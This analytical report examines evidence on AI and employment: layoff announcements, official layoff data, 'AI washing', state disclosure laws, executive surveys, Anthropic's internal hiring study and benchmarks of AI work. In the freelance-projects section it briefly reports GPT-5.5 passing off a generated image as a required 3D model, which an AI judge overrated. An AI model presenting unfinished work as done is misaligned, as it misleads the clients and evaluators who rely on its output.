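Since 2023, Challenger, Gray & Christmas has counted 214,218 job cuts that employers attributed to AI, and its older reports confirm this total. Its *Challenger Report* (2025) gave 71,683 up to November 2025. December 2025 added 142 and 2026 has added 142,393, which accounts for the rest. At the end of October 2026, the total must have been about 193,000. Press reports have attributed a count of 208,000 through October to Goldman Sachs. That doesn't fit Challenger's figures, so it is either a different count or a mistake.

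The monthly counts vary so much that almost any comparison between two months will mislead. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial report, says in its headline that AI layoffs surged 16-fold in November. The figure is correct, but it is that large only because employers attributed just 1,265 cuts to AI in October. November's count was about 60% above the monthly average for 2026.

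An announced cut is also only a plan. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, wrote that employers shed more than 75,000 jobs in November, but they had only announced that they intended to. Some of those jobs will disappear over several years, and some may not disappear at all. Procter & Gamble, the consumer-goods company, said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and named AI among its reasons. As that range shows, the company doesn't yet know how many jobs it will cut.

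Procter & Gamble's plan probably makes up a large part of November's figures. Consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, their highest total since at least 2012. Announced cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, rose to 15,790, from 1,380 in November 2025. If Challenger counted the whole plan under AI, most of the month's AI-attributed cuts may have come from one company. A plan to cut 15,000 jobs evenly over four years removes about 310 a month, but a count of announcements can include all 15,000 at once.

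Challenger also counts hiring plans. Employers announced plans to hire 678,188 people in 2026, almost as many as they planned to cut. About 72% of the planned hires are for seasonal jobs, which don't replace permanent ones, so hires can't simply be subtracted from cuts.

### How large the numbers are

Employers blamed AI for 160% more job cuts in 2026 than in the same months of 2025, while all announced cuts fell by 41%. More than half of that fall came from government, where cuts dropped by 92%, from close to 300,000 to 23,794, for reasons unrelated to AI. The overall fall therefore doesn't show that AI is harmless. Outside government, announced cuts fell by about 23%.

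The smaller total also inflates AI's share. Even if employers had blamed AI for as many cuts in 2026 as in 2025, its share would have risen from 5% to 9%, because they announced far fewer cuts for other reasons.

The 142,393 cuts average about 12,900 a month over eleven months. The official figure for comparison comes from the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks a sample of employers how many people they hired and how many left. JOLTS counts layoffs that took place, whether or not anybody announced them. American employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in October 2026, according to webindia123's *US job openings remain largely unchanged at 7.7 million in October* (2026). The monthly average of AI-attributed cuts would be 0.8% of that, even if all the cuts happened.

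AI accounts for 21% of the job cuts in Challenger's count and 0.8% of the layoffs in JOLTS. Neither is a good estimate of AI's true share of layoffs. The 21% covers only announced cuts, which total about 63,000 a month, or 4% of the layoffs in JOLTS. Small layoffs, such as a restaurant letting two waiters go, usually aren't announced. The 0.8% is calculated as if no unannounced layoff had anything to do with AI, which is probably wrong. JOLTS also includes people dismissed for poor work and seasonal staff whose jobs ended, so its total is bigger than what most people would call layoffs.

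JOLTS at least shows that layoffs aren't unusually high. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2025) recorded 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in October 2025, about 324,000 more than in October 2026. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) put the October 2026 layoff rate at 1% of employment, near its historic low. If AI layoffs had risen enough to matter nationally, layoffs for other reasons would have to have fallen by even more.

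Smaller effects could still exist. In the information sector, which includes software and publishing, layoffs rose by 25,000 in October, when employers attributed only 1,265 job cuts in the whole economy to AI. Employers may have announced some of those layoffs months earlier, and figures for a single industry are noisy. Still, the October figures show how poorly the timing of announcements can match that of layoffs.

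### AI washing

The term "AI washing" first described companies that claimed to use AI when they didn't, and is now used for blaming AI for unrelated job cuts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used it in the newer sense at a summit in India in February 2026. Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman says the quiet part out loud*, quotes him as saying that he didn't know the percentage, but that some companies were doing it, and that there was also "some real displacement by AI of different kinds of jobs". Headlines focused on his remark about AI washing. Because Altman sells AI, admitting that companies exaggerate its effects goes against his commercial interest more than saying that the effects are real and will grow.

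Companies have reasons besides pleasing investors to attribute job cuts to AI. Peter Cohan, who teaches management at Babson College, called AI "the least bad reason companies can use" in an interview for *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?* (Rumage, 2026). He argued that a company that blames tariffs risks an attack from the Trump administration.

In a survey by Resume.org, a website for job seekers, nearly 60% of American hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining cuts or reduced hiring because people view it more favourably than money trouble. Only 9% said AI had fully replaced any roles. Managers who emphasise AI may still be giving a true reason, and a poll by a careers website is not strong evidence of how common the practice is.

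The research firm Forrester concluded that many companies announcing AI-related layoffs lack "mature, vetted AI applications ready to fill those roles". This is good evidence that AI had not taken over the work when those companies made the cuts. It is weaker evidence of AI washing in the strict sense, because a company may sincerely expect AI to do the work next year and cut jobs now that it would otherwise have kept. Rumage cites another survey, of more than 1,000 executives, in which 60% said they had reduced headcount in anticipation of what AI would do, while only 2% had made large reductions because of AI they had put to use.

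If those answers are roughly right, employers have cut far more jobs because of what they expect AI to do than because of what it already does. This difference hardly matters to the people who lost their jobs, but it is very important for predicting what happens next, because a company has to hire again if its AI turns out not to be good enough. Even when a company's AI works very well, it may not be the reason for the cuts, since the company may have needed to cut the same jobs after its sales collapsed.

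Forrester's finding is also getting old. Rumage reported it at the beginning of March 2026, and a company that had no suitable AI system then may well have one by December. In the same article, Max Leaming, head of data science at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, said AI was already more capable than many people were willing to admit. He said a software engineer could build and test an app in about an hour, when it would once have taken three weeks. At Salesforce, AI agents answer support customers and the support staff has shrunk by thousands, which AI washing alone doesn't easily explain.

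Challenger's own figures give a rough idea of how much relabelling may be going on. For most of 2026, technology companies accounted for most of the cuts attributed to AI. Employers across all industries attributed about 88,000 more cuts to AI than in the same months of 2025, yet the technology industry's total cuts, for all reasons, rose by only about 25,000. If the cuts attributed to AI had all been additional, technology's total should have risen much more. Other causes of layoffs probably weakened in technology that year, and companies probably also attributed to AI some cuts they would previously have called restructuring. The totals can't show how much each contributed.

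### What employers tell New York State

New York's version of the WARN Act generally requires employers to file a notice 90 days before a large layoff. Since March 2025, employers have had to indicate on the form, using a checkbox, whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. The state then asks those that tick the box to name the technology.

More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year or so, and the National Law Review reports that none ticked the box attributing layoffs to AI or automation. They included Amazon and Goldman Sachs, which had both talked about AI efficiencies elsewhere. Amazon's unticked box is consistent with its chief executive's statement to investors that AI wasn't really behind the cuts.

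None of the 160 companies ticked the box. If automation had contributed to layoffs at just 1 in 50 of them, and all had answered honestly, the chance of this result would be about 4% (0.98^160). So either automation contributed to very few of these layoffs, or some employers aren't reporting it.

Employers have several reasons not to answer "yes". Doing so leads to a follow-up question and creates an official record that journalists, unions and lawmakers can use. The company could also annoy a supplier, or employees it still needs to persuade to use the same tools. A company that cut jobs because it expects AI to do the work later can reasonably answer "no", since no technology has replaced anyone yet. So can a company that cut jobs to move money into AI products. CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear* reports that many have done this.

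Employers have about as much incentive to say "no" on a government form as to credit AI in front of shareholders, so their answers on the form are not clearly more believable than what they tell shareholders.

The form also covers only large layoffs. Gutstein and Uddin (2025) explain in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs* that a mass layoff requires a notice if it affects at least 250 full-time employees, or at least 25 who make up a third or more of the staff at the site. An office of 200 people that lays off 30 doesn't have to file one.

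### Jobs that disappear without an announcement

Neither Challenger's count nor New York's form includes people a company decided not to hire. The 100-person firm that cut its hiring by 80% without layoffs would have added nothing to Challenger's total. If 1,000 firms each hired about 16 fewer people a quarter, as the Copilot adopters in Raymond and Dillon's study did, the total reduction would be 16,000 hires a quarter, equal to about 40% of the job cuts that employers attribute to AI in an average quarter.

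The count can also miss job cuts that follow when a company takes work away from contractors, as Klarna did. A call-centre operator that dismisses people after losing such work may say only that it lost a client.

These omissions don't cancel out the cuts that employers wrongly blame on AI, because nobody knows the size of either error and they affect different people. The count wrongly includes employees who lost their jobs for some other reason, while the people it misses are mostly applicants, many of them young, who were never hired. Challenger's figure could rise because AI is replacing more workers or only because more employers mention it, and it could fall because companies have switched from layoffs to hiring freezes.

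### Laws that would require disclosure

Giella counts three states that require companies to disclose AI's role in layoffs. California joined them on 30 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 951. According to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), employers there must disclose more when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff. The law does not change how large a layoff must be to require a notice, so smaller cuts remain outside it. It also applies only when AI is the cause, which the employer can best judge and may have reasons to deny.

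New York's legislature went further in June 2026, when both houses passed a bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). These reports could reveal hiring freezes, which layoff notices can't. Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the bill by early September, and lawmakers were urging her to act, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026).

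A bill in the US Senate would collect similar information nationally. Federal agencies, public companies and some private ones would have to report how many jobs they had eliminated, added or left unfilled because of AI, and how many employees they had retrained. As of March 2026, the Senate had not scheduled a vote on it.

The number of jobs left unfilled because of AI would be the most valuable of these figures and the hardest to get right. A company can count the people it dismissed, but it has to estimate how many more people it would have hired without AI. Two companies with identical hiring could report very different numbers, and an auditor would struggle to show that either was wrong.

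## What employers report about AI and their own hiring

Outsiders can't see how a company would have hired without AI, so researchers have asked the people who plan its hiring. Their answers vary widely. In the most careful survey so far, about nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment at their firm. In another, 60% said they had already cut staff because of what they expected AI to do. Companies that use AI heavily often report hiring less but rarely report layoffs. At Anthropic, one of the heaviest users, juniors now make up a much smaller share of technical hires, but the company has roughly tripled in size.

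### Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, put the same questions to senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Each executive estimated how AI had changed the number of people working at their own firm over the previous three years, choosing among five answers that ran from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%. More than 90% chose "no impact". For productivity, meaning sales per employee, 89% did. (In an earlier abstract, Yotzov and colleagues had put the share that saw no impact at "over 80%".)

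| Country | Firms using AI | No effect on employment | Average effect on employment | No effect on productivity | Productivity gain expected in next three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 89% | −0.09% | 91% | 2.3% |
| Britain | 71% | 89% | −0.14% | 89% | 1.9% |
| Germany | 65% | 95% | +0.07% | 91% | 0.9% |
| Australia | 59% | 81% | +0.32% | 79% | 0.9% |
| All four | 69% | over 90% | about 0 | 89% | 1.4% |

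Nearly six in ten of these firms, at a minimum, were using AI and had seen no effect on employment. But their use may have been slight, because a firm counted as using AI if it used any one of several technologies, most commonly a language model for writing text. Yotzov and colleagues note that a US Census Bureau survey found only 18% of American businesses using AI in December 2025, while McKinsey, the consulting firm, put the figure for 2025 at 88% of organisations. Survey results that differ this much on whether companies use AI at all will probably differ even more on how AI has affected their hiring.

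The same executives expected AI to affect employment more over the next three years. While 63% still predicted no effect, 18% predicted a small fall and 8% a large one. The average prediction was a fall of 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American executives expected a fall of 1.2% and British executives 1.4%. The British figure had been 0.8% less than a year before, in early 2025. In response to a follow-up question, some of the British firms that expected a reduction said about two-thirds of it would come from hiring fewer people.

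These averages are rough because Yotzov and colleagues counted every small change as 2.5% and every large one as 7.5%. A firm that expected to halve its workforce, as Klarna did, would count as shrinking by 7.5%. If the 8% of firms that predicted a large fall cut 20% of their staff, the average fall would be about 1.7% instead of 0.7%. The forecasts also leave out companies that don't exist yet and any jobs created elsewhere because AI makes goods cheaper or people richer.

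Employees' forecasts differed from those of executives. The researchers put the same questions to about 3,000 American workers, who expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. The executives' forecast probably deserves more weight, because executives decide how many people to hire. However, they aren't experts on the technology. They used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% didn't use it at all.

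The survey's main strength is its sample. Three central banks and an Australian university recruited the executives without paying them, and staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta verified the American executives' identities. This matters because impostors can make up as much as 80% of respondents when a paid online survey looks for a narrow group such as senior executives, according to research that Yotzov and colleagues cite. Executives in the American and British panels have also long predicted their own firms' sales and employment fairly accurately a year ahead.

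Executives' record of forecasting headcount is weaker evidence that they can judge AI's effect, because they can check a forecast against the payroll a year later but can't check an estimate of AI's effect that way. They may also miss small effects. Hiring fell at the firms in Raymond and Dillon's Copilot study without any change in technical headcount, so an executive at one of them could honestly have answered "no impact". The survey therefore makes it unlikely that AI had changed total employment much at a typical firm by January 2026, but it can't rule out a sharp fall in hiring for a few kinds of job, such as the fall that payroll records show for young workers in occupations exposed to AI.

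### Cuts made in anticipation of AI

Davenport and Srinivasan (2026) surveyed 1,006 executives around the world for *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential*, and 60% reported cuts. According to *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, 39% had made low to moderate reductions in headcount in anticipation of AI, 21% had made large ones, and another 29% were hiring fewer people. Rumage reported that only 2% had made large reductions because of AI they were already using.

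HCAMag's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* reports that 90% of organisations had reduced or frozen hiring, a higher figure that appears to come from the same survey. The three groups above add up to 89%, so the 90% probably includes every company that had cut staff as well as the 29% that had only slowed hiring.

The result was even more lopsided in a survey by Mercer, a workforce consultancy, in which 99% of chief executives expected AI to lead to job cuts. Tom's Hardware points out that Mercer also found many organisations struggling to redesign work around AI, which suggests that many of these chief executives expect savings they don't yet know how to make.

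The findings disagree partly because they concern different points in time. Yotzov and colleagues asked what AI had already done to employment. Davenport and Srinivasan asked what companies had done because of what AI might do later, and Mercer's 99% is a forecast. An executive could truthfully report no effect so far, a hiring freeze in case AI improves, and an expectation of cuts within a few years.

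The two surveys may also differ in how they treat small cuts. If Mercer's question covered cuts of any size, the 99% could include chief executives who expect to lose 5 people out of 10,000 as well as those who expect to lose half the workforce. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives to choose a size, and someone expecting to lose 5 people out of 10,000 would probably choose "no impact".

But wording can't explain the whole difference between the two surveys. Fewer than 10% of the executives in *Firm Data on AI* reported any past effect on employment, up or down. If 60% of comparable firms had already cut staff because of what they expected AI to do, most of the executives who made those cuts must have answered that AI had had no impact. Some might have, if they took "impact" to mean work that software had taken over, but it seems more likely that the two surveys reached different kinds of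 company.

Company size is one likely difference. Yotzov and colleagues, whose samples include many small businesses, found that larger British firms expected AI to reduce employment more than smaller ones did. Gartner, a research and advisory firm, surveyed only companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Angelo (2026) reports in Fortune that 80% of the 350 executives Gartner questioned said their companies had reduced their workforces. But a company that size is nearly always cutting jobs somewhere, often while hiring elsewhere. Gartner also found that cutting staff was not associated with a higher return on investment. If AI had already taken over the work of the people who left, the companies that cut staff should have started to see higher returns than the others, though some of the savings may take longer to appear.

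Other executives have seen little financial benefit either. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. Co-author John Graham told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains executives talk about are still more hoped for than achieved, and that AI is "not really showing up yet in revenue".

Yotzov and colleagues' figures best describe a typical firm. Davenport and Srinivasan's may be more accurate for large companies that have invested heavily in AI, but their 60% is a share of companies, so it doesn't measure how many jobs were lost. If most American employers had been making substantial cuts, layoffs would probably not have stayed near their historic low through October 2026. All of these surveys are also getting old. The executives in *Firm Data on AI* answered by January 2026, before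 Block's cuts and most of the year's improvements in AI agents.

*The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* argues that executives' expectations of AI can reduce employment even if AI doesn't meet them. It mentions a Wall Street Journal report from December that two-thirds of chief executives were freezing hiring because of "looming uncertainty" about the economy and AI. Because that answer combines the two causes, it can't be used to separate their effects. Anticipation also complicates comparisons between jobs that are more and less exposed to AI. If employers stop hiring junior programmers because they expect AI to write the code next year, employment in that occupation falls behind now, and a difference-in-differences estimate will show an effect of AI before AI has done any of the work.

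### Fifty-eight companies that use Claude

For *Working with AI*, Anthropic researchers carried out 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, including hedge funds, law firms, trucking companies and publishers. Two-thirds of these companies were hiring less because of AI. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that the interviews were anonymous and that the researchers looked for a wide range of companies, not a representative sample. The interviews can therefore help explain how AI reduces hiring, but they can't show how common this is among American employers.

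Most of the reductions happened at companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from leaving jobs empty after people resigned. Neely describes a company that introduced an agent to check documents against its approval rules, then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. This is close to the best evidence an employer can give, because the company could compare its new plan with its old one and the agent does the task the reviewers would have done. The number of reviewers would make the evidence more useful, since a 90% cut could mean nine jobs or 900.

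A start-up's claim that it would need four times as many employees without AI is much weaker evidence. 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese article about the study, reports it as an example of reduced hiring. But without AI, the start-up might have done less, raised its prices or never opened, because it could not have afforded most of the extra employees.

Contractors felt the effects first, especially those working abroad, according to Faisal. Nine of the companies had cut back on outsourced work such as software development, customer service and legal services, 虎嗅网 reports. As with Klarna's outsourced customer service, any resulting layoffs would have happened at the suppliers, often in other countries. The finding that only two companies described someone losing an eliminated job may therefore leave out those layoffs.

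Among uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% increased the company's output, 19% cut its costs and 7% directly benefited employees. Faisal presents these figures under the heading "More output, not fewer people", but a company can have both. A firm that produces 20% more with the same staff may also have avoided hiring. The percentages also give every use equal weight, so an agent that replaces ten planned hires counts the same as a tool that speeds up a monthly report.

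Managers may not know how much time AI saves. An executive at one company found that employees didn't want to reveal how much time they saved because they hoped to use the extra ten hours a week to walk their dogs. Only 1% of the uses with a clear benefit gave employees more rest, but that figure is too low if other employees are also hiding their spare hours. Companies can also overestimate the savings. Some heavy users sent colleagues long AI-written messages that interviewees called "Claude grenades", including seven pages of instructions for an IT team. The time recipients spend working out what these messages mean offsets some of the time the sender saves.

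The companies also differed on what to do with junior jobs. One decided that it no longer needed junior analysts because executives could use AI to write their own SQL queries (commands that retrieve information from a database). Neely thinks this is a mistake, since junior analysts learn to question results by writing and defending those queries. Law firms faced a similar problem when AI began drafting some legal documents that juniors used to write, but they kept juniors involved by having them review the drafts with senior lawyers.

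Because Anthropic interviewed its own customers, the effects probably look larger than they would at an average employer. Anthropic also has an interest in reporting few layoffs, because layoffs might frighten its customers' employees and politicians. These biases distort the results in different directions, so the pattern of fewer hires with few layoffs is more believable than the exact numbers. Yotzov and colleagues support that pattern, having found that British firms expected most of their staff reductions to come from hiring less.

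Two-thirds of Anthropic's customers were hiring less, but fewer than one in ten firms reported any effect on employment to Yotzov and colleagues. Much of the gap must come from comparing keen users of AI with ordinary firms. Some may come from how executives understand the question. If a company with 500 employees expected to need 550 next year but now plans to stay at 500 because of AI, then AI has reduced employment by 9% compared with the earlier plan. An executive who only compares next year's headcount with today's will see no change.

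### Anthropic's study of its own staff

*How employment is changing at Anthropic*, by Wilmers and colleagues, uses company records that outside researchers almost never see, including hiring data, logs of AI use and interviewers' assessments of job candidates. Between early 2025 and mid-2026, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of the company's technical hires and from 21% to 14% of its technical staff. The junior share in non-technical departments changed little, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study.

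These are shares of a workforce that was growing extremely fast. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* reports that Anthropic had tripled in size over the past year and that its number of technical jobs was still rising. Technical staff also fell from 61% to 56% of all employees, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告* (2026) notes. The shares can be turned into rough numbers:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| All employees (start = 100) | 100 | 300 |
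| Technical staff | 61 | 168 |
| Junior technical staff | 13 | 24 |

If the company tripled in size over the period these shares cover, it ended with about 80% more junior technical staff than it started with. If its technical hiring also tripled, it hired as many juniors as before, because 9% of the new total equals 27% of the old one. The headline of Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring; Experts Question the Report* (2026) is therefore easy to misread, since the shares show a large relative decline for juniors but don't establish that Anthropic hired fewer of them.

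There is reasonable evidence that AI caused at least part of this shift. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software-engineering managers said they had reduced hiring because of AI. That month, engineering and research teams also gave lower priority to hiring juniors. Job advertisements for juniors had fallen especially sharply since December 2025, and in January, teams that relied heavily on Claude began discussing needing fewer juniors.

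However, the study measures the decline from early 2025, so some of it may have happened before those discussions began. Anthropic also became much richer and better known over the same period, which would have made it easier to recruit experienced engineers whether or not AI could do junior work. The steady junior share in non-technical departments counts somewhat against this explanation, since they were part of the same successful company. But competition for experienced AI researchers and engineers is unusually fierce, so the junior shares in technical and non-technical departments might have diverged anyway.

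The study's most quoted figure, that AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August 2026, needs even more care. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1. 凤凰网's *看完Anthropic内部工作报告，真替应届生捏把汗* (2026) explains that if an employee runs three agents at once for an hour, they count as three hours. The study also assumes that every employee works 40 hours a week. If they worked 60, the company-wide ratio would be 4 to 1.

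The date when agents overtook employees depends on the count. 华尔街见闻 gives March 2026, including agents that run without an employee directing them, while Bot Mutiny, relying on the Guardian, gives May. Park reports that interactive sessions spent about 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond.

Anthropic's employees seem to produce more. Engineers submitted about five times as many code changes per person as in December 2025. Wilmers and colleagues also compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and found that the adopters' code output rose considerably. They acknowledge that engineers didn't adopt agents at random and that more code isn't necessarily better or more useful to the business, although they found no sign that quality had fallen.

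Some of the time saved goes into managing the agents. Work such as planning for agents and monitoring them rose from 10% to 22% of employees' activity, judging by summaries of their chats with Claude. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*). This helps explain how a company can hand so much work to AI and still want more people, especially those experienced enough to judge what the agents produce. In interviewers' notes on candidates, Anthropic's hiring managers now put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement and less on technical execution.

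Wilmers and colleagues also calculate that Anthropic earned two to four times as much revenue per employee as Google and Meta did at the same age. That fits the idea that AI lets a company grow with fewer people, but the comparison has the same weakness as Klarna's revenue per employee. Unlike Google in 2003, Anthropic depends on enormous amounts of rented computing power, and most of the people who build and run the data centres that supply it aren't Anthropic employees.

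Outside researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, according to Bot Mutiny. The Guardian said Anthropic could list on the stock market as soon as November, so the company had a reason to impress investors, as Klarna did before its own listing. Anthropic did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. Park points out that nobody outside the company can reproduce the results, because Anthropic published only summary figures and charts.

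The motive is a good reason to distrust the study's emphasis, but a weaker reason to reject its findings. Some of them are awkward for a company selling AI agents, which would probably not choose to advertise that agents mostly wait for instructions or that staff struggle to keep up with their output. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) makes the more specific criticism that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If it doesn't, the agents' working hours measure cost as much as achievement.

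One outside estimate supports the account of rapid growth. The investor Paul Kedrosky puts median employee tenure at Anthropic at roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*. If a company's headcount triples in a year at a steady rate and nobody leaves, median tenure would be about eight months. Anthropic has kept hiring, whatever effect AI has had on the mix of people it hires.

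Anthropic's description of itself as a possible leading indicator for the rest of the economy is harder to defend. It bases this on having reorganised its work around AI more thoroughly than most employers. Other companies may well change their hiring in similar ways as AI agents spread, but few will triple in size at the same time, and that growth protected the number of junior jobs at Anthropic. At a company whose technical staff stayed the same size, a fall in the junior share from 21% to 14% would mean a third fewer junior employees.

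## Task substitution and productivity in knowledge work

AI can only have replaced workers if it does enough of their work. As of late 2026, AI can do enough programming to explain why some firms hire fewer junior programmers. In other office work, the best models match professionals on most short, well-specified tasks, but they complete only about one in six larger freelance projects to a standard clients would accept. US productivity, or output per hour worked, has grown faster than it did in the 2010s, but still far too slowly to suggest mass replacement. Economists disagree about how much of that growth comes from AI.

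### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can complete paid projects from beginning to end. It uses 240 projects that freelancers on Upwork had already completed for clients, such as animated advertisements, product designs and floor plans. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work, which human evaluators compare with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects for which a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good. The average project took the professional 28.9 hours and was worth $633, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

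When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects (6 of 240). By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% (38 of 240), ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5 because evaluators had scored only 218 of its projects by then. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since July, so the current rate is probably higher.

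Some of the improvement comes from fairer testing. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had only an hour per project and lacked much of the software they needed. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their drafts. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the time limit and software had improved, so better models probably account for most of the later rise.

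A success rate of 15.8% can still save time. Suppose a freelancer lets AI attempt every project first and redoes whatever fails. On average this saves 15.8% of 28.9 hours, or about 4.6 hours per project, so it pays if briefing the AI and checking its work take less than that. At the original 2.5%, the limit was 43 minutes. (This treats failed attempts as worthless, which is too harsh if the freelancer can reuse parts of them.)

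AI isn't always cheaper than a professional. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on computing per project. If every attempt cost that much, each accepted project would cost about $950, compared with the professional's average of $633. The actual cost was lower because most attempts stayed under the cap.

Checking the work also takes skill. When the Center for AI Safety had an AI judge grade the projects, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, almost three times the share that human evaluators accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture was supposed to show a 3D model, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and only someone who opened the model would notice that it was malformed.

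### Office tasks

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including preparing a price quote for medical equipment and answering a question about a government savings plan. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and either choose the better one or call a tie.

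The same model therefore scored 6.3% on one test of paid work and 84.9% on another. The kind of work matters more than its length. Freelance projects mostly call for video, design or audio, which models handle less well than text, while GDPval mostly calls for research and writing. GDPval tasks are also shorter, taking a person 7 hours on average, about a quarter as long as a freelance project, but this doesn't explain the gap, because AI did no worse on the longer freelance projects than on the shorter ones. OpenAI describes GDPval's tasks as drawn from the real work of experienced professionals, but Brand and Burnham note that experts devised them for the test, whereas the freelance projects had real clients.

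GDPval may now be too easy to distinguish the best models from professionals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, omits it from the results tables but includes AutomationBench, a test of work across several office applications. Astra scored 41.4% on that test, up from 18.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* still uses the GDPval tasks but ranks models only against each other, so a high rank doesn't show that a model is better than a person.

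On longer professional work, the best models still fail more often than they succeed. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers 122 tasks from 55 branches of industry, has a top pass rate of 45.9%. GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6% of the tasks, while OpenAI reports 59.3% for the same model on Agents' Last Exam. The two figures support different conclusions, and they probably come from different versions of the test or different scoring rules.

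### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, measures progress by the length of the tasks they complete. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. That length is the model's time horizon. A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that take skilled people 27 hours, and the model may finish much sooner.

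The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the horizon at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted the same tasks.

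The exact number of hours is less certain than the trend. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's horizons, allowing for uncertainty in how long people need to complete the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that large would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. At the current rate of progress, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months, so the same error would shift a forecast of when AI will manage week-long programming tasks by months.

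The type of task is a more serious limit. According to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR chose its original tasks to represent skills for research and software engineering. In those fields, longer tasks tend to be harder for AI. The Center for AI Safety found no such pattern in freelance work, where a model that finishes hours of coding in minutes can fail to transcribe a short piece of music. METR's 27 hours therefore can't be converted into three and a half days of an accountant's or designer's work.

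Models are also weaker at tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models partly by rewarding correct results, which is easy when software can check the answer and hard when nobody knows for months whether a decision was right. This helps explain why evidence of substitution appeared first in programming.

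### Why passing a test is not the same as filling a job

| Test | Work covered | What the score measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | Projects at least as good as the professional's | 15.8% (Fable 5, July 2026) |
| GDPval | 1,320 office tasks | Tasks on which experts prefer the AI's version or call a tie | 84.9% (GPT-5.5, April 2026) |
| METR's time horizon | Mostly software tasks | Length of task a model completes half the time | Up to 27 hours (November 2026) |

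All of these tests give the AI a task that somebody has already defined. In a job, much of the work is finding out what the client or manager wants, noticing that the request makes no sense, and changing the plan when something goes wrong. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply the necessary files and leave out irrelevant ones. The Remote Labor Index excludes customer service, tutoring and other work that requires talking to the client, and work whose success takes a long time to judge.

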